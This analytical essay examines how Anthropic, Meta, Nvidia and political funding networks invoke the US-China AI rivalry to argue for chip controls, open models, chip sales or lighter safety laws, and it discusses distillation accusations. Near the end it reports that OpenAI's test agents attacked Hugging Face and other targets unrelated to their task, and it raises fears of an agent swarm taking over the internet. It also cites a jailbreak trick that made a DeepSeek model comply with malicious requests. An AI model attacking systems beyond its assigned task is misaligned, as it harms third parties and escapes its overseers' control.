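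The cause is China's limited access to the machines that make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that manufacturers use for the most advanced chips, and export restrictions stop it from selling them to China. This is why Chhabra called chipmaking equipment America's most durable leverage. A full set of chipmaking machines can produce chips for years, whereas each smuggled chip adds only one to China's supply.

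Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the most detailed version of the argument, adds forecasts. According to one analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. According to another study, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened its restrictions. Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead, and thought that tighter controls and action against copying might extend the lead to 12 to 24 months.

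Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation suggests the figure is plausible. If Chinese developers have one-eleventh of the compute and learn every new efficiency trick as soon as their American competitors do, they can match a given American model once efficiency has improved elevenfold. At Amodei's figure of fourfold a year, that takes about 21 months. It takes longer if some of the improvement comes from better chips, which the controls would also keep from China.

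The same calculation is less favorable to Anthropic's argument if progress speeds up, as the company expects. If progress were tenfold a year, Chinese developers would make up the difference in about 12 and a half months. Faster progress shortens the lead as long as both sides learn the same methods.

Anthropic argues that better methods won't make up for China having fewer chips. Finding a better method takes many experiments, experiments take compute, and AI models increasingly do some of the research themselves, so the country with more compute should also develop better methods. This may be right, but only if American developers keep their discoveries from their Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Amodei expected both American and Chinese labs to adopt DeepSeek's innovations soon. If Chinese labs still adopt American ideas that quickly, the lead depends mainly on the number of chips.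 This helps explain why Anthropic came to care so much about Chinese labs learning from Claude.

### Why the lead would matter

In January 2025, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. Several American companies would certainly have those chips, and he described two possible worlds depending on whether China had them too. If it did, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might then make their lead last, because AI can help build better AI.

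404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up the argument as a choice between living under all-powerful AI owned by Americans or by the Chinese. That is a bit unfair to Amodei, who said he wanted China to enjoy the scientific and medical benefits and miss out only on military dominance. He later said democratic governments and AI companies might also abuse the technology. But even a perfect chip policy would determine only which country has the power, not who controls it within that country.

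The evidence that AI will decide military power is strongest for hacking. Chhabra told senators that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic also cited Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with the model's help than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government would have had the first chance to use it against American systems.

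Beyond hacking, the case relies heavily on analogies. Amodei wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But wars also use up ships and ammunition, and Chhabra pointed out that China's shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times America's. He concluded that China could make better use of powerful AI if it had it, but the gap also suggests that better models alone might not win a war. Amodei replied to those who trust in nuclear deterrence that powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He admitted that this might not be feasible, but thought the stakes too high to take the chance. That is a fair argument for precautions, but how far they should go depends on the cost of the controls, which Nvidia puts much higher than Anthropic does.

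By May 2026 Anthropic had turned the two worlds into two scenarios for 2028. In the first, policymakers close the gaps in the controls, stop Chinese labs from copying American models, and speed up the use of AI in democracies. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. China doesn't match a big American advance in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules. Most of the world relies on American AI.

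In the second scenario, policymakers do too little or loosen the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China makes up for this by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres offer cheap, good-enough AI across poorer countries. Anthropic's introduction describes Chinese companies "even overtaking America", but in the full version of the scenario they remain slightly behind. The scenario closely resembles Anthropic's account of 2026, with two more years of progress on both sides.

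The scenarios show what Anthropic wants and fears, but they don't test the policy, since everything goes right in one and nearly everything goes wrong in the other. Anthropic doesn't consider a 2028 in which the US tightens the controls and China keeps up anyway, or one in which American companies win a long lead and use it to develop AI faster.

### Close competitors, Chinese and American

Anthropic also argues that a narrow American lead is bad for safety. It says that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models quickly, "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures". It adds that governments may put off regulating AI for fear of falling behind.

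Anthropic then cites evidence about how careful Chinese developers are. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that American labs cut corners because Chinese labs are close behind, which is what Anthropic needs to show here.

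Even if the claim is true, a company that skips tests because a competitor a few weeks behind might release first would do so whether that competitor was in Hangzhou or San Francisco. If anything, the pressure should be greater between American labs, because they sell to the same customers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and it says that Chinese open-weight models lag well behind in sales to businesses, so by its own account it is more likely to lose customers to another American developer than to DeepSeek.

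Anthropic expects American firms to feel competitive pressure, but the only cause it gives is that Chinese labs are close. In its good scenario for 2028, a few labs share the frontier, all of them American, but Anthropic doesn't describe how they would affect one another. When it discusses relations between American labs, it wants them to share intelligence about Chinese copying.

Competition with China differs from competition among American companies in two ways. The fear that makes governments reluctant to regulate is a fear of other countries, which competition among American companies wouldn't produce in the same way. And Congress can make every American developer run the same tests, but it can't do that to a developer in China. Amodei's January 2026 essay, a long survey of AI's dangers, briefly sketches a plan that fits this second difference. Discussing the risk of AI acting on its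 own, he wrote that the commercial race between AI companies would keep intensifying and make it harder to concentrate on that risk, and that he believed "the only solution is legislation". Near the end, he wrote that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer, which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, while laws and industry standards would deal with the race between companies.

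That plan is coherent, but *2028* contains only the first half of it. It proposes closing gaps in the chip controls, restricting access to American models, deterring copying, and promoting American AI abroad. None of these measures would make a developer use any of a 12-month lead for testing, and a lab a year ahead of China would still have a reason to hurry if its nearest American competitor were two weeks behind.

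The omission matters because the passage is about why companies rush, yet it leaves out their nearest competitors. It doesn't show displacement in Anthropic's writing as a whole. The January essay, also public, named the commercial race plainly. In June, a month after *2028*, Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the government to have the power to block their release. But someone who read only *2028* could conclude that American labs would have time to be careful once China was far enough behind.

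Anthropic says the word "race" can give the false impression of a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It prefers to describe a continuing contest on four fronts: the most capable models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. A few paragraphs later, it calls the competition for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute". Chhabra had told senators that the race was "ours to lose".

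If the race has no finish line, democracies will have to renew a two-year lead indefinitely while China builds up its own chip industry. Yet Anthropic also describes a chance to "lock in" a lead. Amodei thought that chip controls could hold China back for a few years at most, because after that it would make its own chips. The controls therefore matter far more if those few years turn out to be decisive.

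### The distillation accusations

In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei took no position on reports that Chinese labs had trained their models on the outputs of Western ones. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. The company said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

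Distillation is training one model on another's answers, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic acknowledged this but objected to who was doing it, how, and for what purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* describes the alleged method. The labs bought access through resellers, who spread the requests over large pools of accounts and mixed them with ordinary traffic. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once. The labs were exposed by their prompts, which were very numerous, repetitive and aimed at a few skills. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

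The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports more than 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek, though named in headlines, accounted for about 1% of the total. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attribution, citing internet addresses, account data and unnamed partners who had seen similar activity. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that CNN had asked all three companies for comment, but the article included no replies.

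In its accusation, Anthropic warned that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so people could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that Chinese labs could pass the model's abilities to the military and the surveillance services. It also made a commercial complaint, that "competitors" can acquire another lab's capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Earlier that month, OpenAI had complained to a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs.

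Both complaints can be justified, and the same measures would satisfy both, so it is hard to tell how much each matters to Anthropic. Each could arise without the other. If an American start-up secretly did the same thing, Anthropic would lose just as much money, but the worry about the Chinese military would disappear. If a Chinese lab built an equally capable model by its own efforts and published it without safeguards, it would raise nearly all of the security worries and none of the complaints about copying.

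Some of Anthropic's requests to Congress would also serve both national security and its own commercial interests. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chhabra said that this put national security ahead of near-term profit and that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no other frontier developer had done it. He then asked Congress and the administration to consider industry-wide restrictions. These would close a gap, because a Chinese firm that loses Claude can turn to another American model, but they would also make Anthropic's competitors give up the same customers. He also proposed voluntary safety standards among allies, which he expected to strengthen the preference for American models.

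The legal position seems less clear than the word "theft" suggests. The February complaint was about broken terms of service. By May Anthropic was describing "systematic industrial espionage", but it also wanted Congress to clarify that such attacks are illegal, which would probably be unnecessary if the law were clear. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. The copyright suits against Anthropic raise a similar question about its own training data.

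It is also debatable whether the accusations strengthen the case for chip controls. Liu reported that Anthropic argued they do, because Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on American models and because copying at this scale takes advanced chips. The first point helps explain how labs with few chips stay close. But it also means that a lab can make up for missing chips by questioning someone else's model, so chip controls alone won't hold it back as much as Amodei suggested in January 2025. The second point would be stronger with an estimate of how much compute the copying took. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved.

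Just Security concluded that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". This is probably true of the industry, but the figures for February don't show that DeepSeek relied on more than engineering to build V3 or R1. Amodei had credited V3 to "genuine and impressive" engineering while taking the company's own account at face value.

In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen, in a letter that Reuters obtained. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted a reply from Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common throughout the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Critics had already accused Anthropic of stoking fears to limit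 competition, according to The Decoder's article on Amodei's January essay. In September Anthropic named seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to a summary by the news aggregator ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). If that figure is right, this operation was about nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined.

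Amodei was calling for export restrictions on chips well before Anthropic accused anyone of copying Claude, so an interest in stopping copying doesn't explain where the company's position came from. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) noted that Anthropic had consistently supported the restrictions.

### Do the controls work?

The most common objection is that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Chinese developers that can't rely on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls, and that there is little sign that these programmes threaten the American lead. Amodei adds that selling chips to China won't make it "addicted" to them, because China is determined to make its own whatever the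 US does.

This shows that China already wanted to be self-sufficient, but the controls may still have changed its efforts. A government can want a domestic chip industry for years while its companies keep buying better foreign chips. Once the companies can't buy those chips, they want a domestic industry too. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow progress towards self-sufficiency. He may be right, but someone who wants to buy American chips has an interest in saying this.

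The disagreement is largely about timing. Amodei believes that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that those years probably include the critical period for AI. If so, it hardly matters that the controls help Huawei in the 2030s. If powerful AI takes much longer, the United States may have given up its customers and some of its leverage for a lead that ends too soon. Amodei says he would oppose the sales even then, because they would only give China a boost while it built its own industry. His reasoning depends on the disputed assumption that selling chips does little to slow Chinese chipmakers.

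A related objection is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. In January 2025 Amodei said the controls weren't the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because the company's resources weren't much smaller than those of American labs. By May 2026 Anthropic was emphasizing the shortage of compute instead. It agreed that Chinese labs were innovating, but said they hadn't made up for the shortage, and that the labs' own executives blamed the controls for it. Both accounts can be true, because the controls had had more time to work and frontier training needed far more chips than before. But if DeepSeek wasn't short of chips when it released V3 and R1, those models are weak evidence of how a shortage affects Chinese labs.

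Open-weight models raise another problem, because Chinese labs that can't compete on raw capability may win users worldwide by giving away models that developers can run without US permission. Anthropic answers that businesses still prefer closed frontier models, that investors have begun to worry about how the Chinese companies will make money, and that those companies now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. These points concern how far the strategy will succeed, but they don't address whether the controls encouraged it. In Anthropic's own bad scenario, cheap Chinese models also win a rapidly growing share of the world market. Anthropic explains that China could export its older chips because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, would be meeting demand in China.

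Export controls can also be evaded. Amodei argued in January 2025 that smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. Since then, Anthropic reports, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, which is still below the $10 billion that Amodei thought would be hard to hide. Remote access may be a larger gap, and it requires no smuggling. According to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

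These facts show that Chinese companies go to some trouble to get American chips, which is decent evidence that the controls hurt. How much they have slowed Chinese AI is harder to say. Chhabra told senators that the important question was where the competition would stand without the controls, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's reading of the evidence makes the effect even harder to judge, because it credits the controls when Chinese models lag, but blames loopholes and copying when they catch up and asks for stricter controls. Each explanation could be correct. A fairer test would be whether a Chinese lab could train on Chinese chips, without copying American models, and stay within a few months of the frontier for a year or two. If one did, that would be strong evidence against the controls. A gap that widened after the US closed the Southeast Asian route would be evidence for them.

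## How Meta, Nvidia and industry campaigns draw other policies from the same rivalry

Anthropic argues that democracies need to stay ahead of China and should therefore keep their best chips out of Chinese hands. Other companies also want to stay ahead but favor different policies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants American companies to publish models that anyone can download, including people in China. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip maker Nvidia until November 2026, wanted to sell China the chips. Political groups funded by investors and technology executives cite the rivalry to oppose the kind of safety laws that Anthropic supports.

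### Meta's case for open models

In a July 2024 open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg argued that keeping American models closed, as some people wanted, wouldn't stop China from getting them. He said that America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies aren't secure enough to prevent the theft. He concluded that closed models would end up with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without. He thought the United States would do better to build an open ecosystem and have its leading companies work closely with the government and its allies.

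Theft is a problem for anyone who thinks closed models are safe. But an attempted theft can fail or take a year, whereas publishing a model makes it available immediately. Anthropic also worries about theft and asks for better security at AI companies, while Zuckerberg more or less assumed poor security.

He was open about Meta's commercial reasons. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, he wrote, so giving them away didn't hurt its revenue the way it would hurt a closed developer's. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform again, as it had on Apple's.

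A year later, Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason to be careful about which models Meta published (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In August 2026 he promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". If open models are as important to American leadership as he claimed in the 2024 letter, the interruption was a business decision that also hurt the country, but he didn't discuss that harm.

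That promise comes from a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, in which Zuckerberg gives a fuller version of the argument about China:

1. The countries that lead in AI will determine how far democratic values, prosperity and security spread.
2. The best way for the United States to lead is to distribute its AI widely, including open models.
3. The lead is short, because competitors copy innovations within months.
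4. The government should therefore speed up construction of power plants and data centres, keep the chip controls, and avoid delaying American models.

He names China only twice, both times as a country that builds faster than the United States. In one passage, he says countries like China add at least a gigawatt of nuclear capacity every other week. That can't be right, since at that rate China would double its nuclear fleet of roughly 60 gigawatts in a little over two years. His general point still holds, because China adds several gigawatts of other generating capacity every week.

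The third step has a bigger problem, because Zuckerberg draws a conclusion about countries from a remark about companies. He calls AI probably "the most competitive industry in history" and says that even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable, because people always want the most advanced model. That is competition for customers, and many of Meta's strongest competitors are American. In the next sentence he treats the two months as a measure of how narrow America's lead is, and concludes that the country must "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that phrase as an example of the story of a race between superpowers, but doesn't mention that Zuckerberg got there from a remark about the market.

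The gap between the countries may be much wider than two months. A US Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. The size of the gap matters for Zuckerberg's claim that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put the country's leadership at serious risk, because a month is half of a two-month lead but only an eighth of an eight-month one.

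If every American model waited a month for testing, each would come out a month late, but the delays wouldn't add up because engineers could spend that month working on the next model. The rules would slow development more if they also stopped a company from using the model internally during testing, especially once models do much of the research.

Zuckerberg accepts that extra time may be worthwhile when the American lead is more than a few months. He mainly objects to a fixed timetable for government review. Instead, he wants developers to give the government copies of unfinished models, along with engineers to help it fix weaknesses in critical systems. Officials would see dangerous abilities earlier than in a review of the finished model, but would have no power to stop its release. Two months earlier, Amodei had asked for the government to have that power.

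Much of his case depends on his claim that falling behind in AI would "almost certainly" be a worse security problem than any specific problem that comes up in developing it. He gives no argument for this. People who fear losing control of AI think the opposite, and one of them, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2026) that governments should help bring about a pause.

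Zuckerberg and Anthropic both support export controls on chips, which Zuckerberg says have slowed foreign labs. They disagree about distillation. Anthropic describes the large-scale distillation of Claude as industrial espionage. Zuckerberg says the United States can't lead in open models if it restricts distillation, and he wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". That principle doesn't excuse fake accounts, but it would otherwise allow a Chinese lab to learn from Claude, just as it would allow Meta to. He also opposes restrictions on Americans using Chinese open models.

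Combining chip controls with open models is a little awkward, because the controls make it harder for a Chinese lab to train a strong model, while an American open model gives it one for free. Zuckerberg could reply that the lab would copy the important ideas within months anyway, and that it is better for the world to build on American models than on Chinese ones. This is a reasonable defence of publishing a model that is already a few months old, but it works less well for the newest one, since he himself says those months are what make a lead valuable.

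The essay discusses competition between labs, so it is not a case of displacement. Zuckerberg complains that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, and says that if they lead, power will shift from individuals to large institutions. He also writes that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't give it substantial compute to do so will "inherently fall behind", meaning behind other labs in any country.

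### Nvidia's case for selling chips to China

Nvidia sells chips to the companies competing to build the best AI model rather than competing with them. A Chinese AI developer is therefore a potential customer, and the competitor Nvidia worries about is Huawei.

Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, its programming platform, and moving to another company's chips takes work. Fortune (2025) quoted Huang as saying that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and that it would be a mistake not to have them build on American technology. He argues that if they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will write for Huawei's, improve its software, and create a complete alternative that China can export. Export controls would then produce the competitor that Washington fears. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia* (2026), Huang says the race is about "which stack the world runs on",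 meaning the chips and the layers of software on top of them. He adds that America wins when Chinese open models run best on American hardware.

Huang sees a better DeepSeek model running on Nvidia chips as an American success, and Amodei sees it as a danger, because they disagree about what the United States should be ahead in. Amodei wants the country to have the most capable models during a few critical years, while Huang wants the world to depend on an American platform for decades.

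They do overlap on the newest chips. According to Wccftech, Huang said China should not have Blackwell or Rubin, Nvidia's two most advanced chip families. But The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had at one point pressed the government for permission to sell Blackwell there, which the Trump administration never granted. Withholding the best chips weakens Huang's argument somewhat, since customers who can only buy older ones have a reason to keep looking for another supplier.

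Huang offered Nvidia's sales as evidence that the controls had backfired, saying in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero. IndraStra's *Nvidia CEO Defends Chip Sales to China Amid US Export Tensions* (2026) gives less dramatic figures from the research firm IDC, which found that Chinese chip makers had nearly 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025 and that Nvidia still led. Huang had predicted large gains by Chinese suppliers, but those gains also fit Anthropic's view that Beijing would have built up its own suppliers with or without the controls.

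The Trump administration came to accept much of Huang's argument. In March 2025, when companies submitted proposals for the AI Action Plan, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). By that summer Huang had personally lobbied Trump, who lifted a ban on the H20, the chip Nvidia had made for China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell the Chinese enough for their developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The remark infuriated Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the chip.

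In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the rule that followed in January limited sales to China to half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, required independent laboratories in the US to test the chips, and imposed a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

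Huang's lobbying is better evidence that companies' arguments affected policy than the resemblances between their submissions and the Action Plan. He made an unusual argument and lobbied for months, and then officials gave nearly the same reasons for doing what he had asked. This isn't proof, because the White House adviser David Sacks also believed that Chinese AI should run on American chips and may not have needed persuading.

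Beijing then limited imports of the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. That month, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips and planned no further sales.

These restrictions count against Amodei's claim that selling American chips does little to slow Chinese chip makers. If Beijing agreed with him, it would have little reason to keep out chips that its companies badly wanted. Like Huang, it apparently thinks that imports would leave China more dependent. Officials might also have feared hidden surveillance features or wanted something to bargain with. But if Huang is right about dependence, his policy has a practical problem, because the Chinese government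 understands this as well as he does and can refuse the chips.

Nvidia has a strong commercial incentive to sell to China. Huang estimated that permitted sales there could bring in as much as $50 billion a year. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia didn't need these sales to survive, since it could lose them and still double its revenue in a year.

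In April, Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The article reports that Nvidia stopped the sales after Huang left. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason for the decision, and nobody at Nvidia seems to have said publicly that Huang was wrong.

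### China as a reason not to regulate

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, cited the rivalry with China in their campaign against it. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models before releasing them. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to write to their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had written that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance with it.

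The final bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The strength of the warning depends on how many weeks and dollars testing would add to projects of that size, and a slogan doesn't include that estimate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was, so the veto isn't good evidence that the China argument worked.

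According to Transformer, Meta funds an advocacy group with a similar message, the American Edge Project, which ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI rules, Kelly said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. This argument is weaker than the one about state laws, because an American law isn't necessarily bad even if Chinese propagandists like it.

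The largest of these efforts is Leading the Future, a network of political funds launched in August 2025. Its backers are Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity, according to the launch announcement reprinted in AlbanyCEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). They had committed more than $100 million by the launch. The network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, one of its leaders said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that its candidates would pass a national framework that "wins the race against China" and protects children.

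Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, runs ads calling for federal rules in place of state ones. The group also paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about Chinese AI, according to a WIRED investigation described in IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. It spent about $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. But Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. After the primary, Brockman, who had already given $25 million that year, withdrew a planned donation of the same amount because OpenAI's employees protested.

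*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of it goes to elections. So the developer that argues hardest for holding China back has helped to fund the opponents of a network that says regulation would help China. Amodei sees no contradiction, because he expects chip controls to give American developers enough time to follow safety rules.

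OpenAI's position had also changed by then. In May 2026 it joined Anthropic in supporting an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI developers, like laws in California and New York. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said similar laws in several big states would amount to a national standard. In the same week he suggested a global system for governing AI that could include China. Fourteen months earlier, he had listed state laws among China's strategic advantages. A developer that really expected safety reports to make the United States lose its lead would probably not support another law requiring them.

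The following week, the White House postponed an executive order on AI safety, reportedly because of the race with China. Days earlier, during Trump's summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States could discuss AI safety with China because it was ahead. Officials thus treated the American lead as large enough to allow safety talks with China, but apparently not a safety order at home. If the reports are right, the postponement shows the race affecting policy more clearly than anything in the fight over SB 1047, because officials themselves gave China as the reason. It doesn't show that any company persuaded them, and they may have cited China to explain a decision they made for other reasons.

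### What the disagreement shows

| | Claim about China | Main request | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | With enough advanced chips, China could match or overtake American AI | Keep chips and chipmaking machines from China | Sells no chips, and competes with Chinese models |
| Meta | China builds faster, and the American lead is short | Open models, freedom to distil, no delays to releases | Gains from wide use of its models and from learning from competitors' models |
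| Nvidia, under Huang | Without American chips, China will build and export a rival platform | Permission to sell chips to China | Up to $50 billion a year in sales |
| Leading the Future | The wrong policies would let China take the lead | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Its donors run or invest in AI companies |

The table shows that "America must stay ahead of China" settles very little about policy by itself. Each company has to add a second claim to reach the policy it supports, and most of the disagreement is about those second claims. Every company finds in the rivalry a reason for what it already wanted, but that doesn't prove China is a pretext, because companies can share a real concern and still disagree about how to respond.

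Anthropic adds that AI will become decisive within a few years and that China's main shortage is chips. Nvidia adds that buyers of American chips will stay dependent on them. Meta adds that copying happens too fast for secrecy to help much, and Leading the Future adds that state laws would slow developers down enough to matter. If Amodei is right about the timing, Huang's advice would have helped China most in the years when that help was most dangerous. So at least one of them was giving the government bad advice about China, even if both were sincere.

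The second claims also match the companies' interests quite closely, which is more suspicious than the shared premise. This may be partly because the beliefs came first. People who expected AI to be dangerous founded Anthropic, and someone who had spent thirty years building a chip platform would naturally think that platforms decide who wins. But companies also choose which of their beliefs to spend money on. Meta gives up little by supporting chip controls, since it buys chips and doesn't sell them to China, whereas its stand on distillation could save it a lot of work. An official who hears any of these arguments can grant the point about China and ask for evidence on the second claim, where a company's word is least reliable.

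## Amodei's 2026 proposal to slow down, and the limit China sets on it

Meta, Nvidia and the Leading the Future network disagreed about chips and open models, but none of them asked American developers to slow down. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of those developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", saying a slowdown might become necessary. Two months later, Dario Amodei proposed that American companies slow down together, but only as much as their lead over China allows.

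### What the employees asked for

The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own, but they didn't say whether companies or countries faced more of it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, endorsed the request and pointed out that the signatories were asking for preparation, not yet for a slowdown.

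Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, counted more than 1,300 signatures on the letter, from every American frontier developer. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they wrote that the letter depends on three unstated claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good way to handle the danger. They saw real evidence of progress towards automation, but were less sure how much it would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They still recommended preparing for it.

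OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter from their official accounts, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Their support required little of them, since the letter was a request for government action and left the decision to slow down for later. But both companies had now endorsed a public statement that competition keeps developers from slowing down alone.

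AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction, which could be the United States alone or the whole world. The project's long-term plan puts an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but the post suggests that in practice it may be better to start with domestic regulation.

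### Evaluators, coordination and talks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei says that slowing down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. Two things changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). And during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He warned other companies against treating this as OpenAI's problem alone, since milder incidents had happened across the industry, including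 at Anthropic.

He also wrote that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" that makes such dangers worse. The essay is the hardest case for anyone who accuses the companies of displacement, because the head of a frontier developer blames commercial competition for making AI more dangerous and asks the competitors to restrain it.

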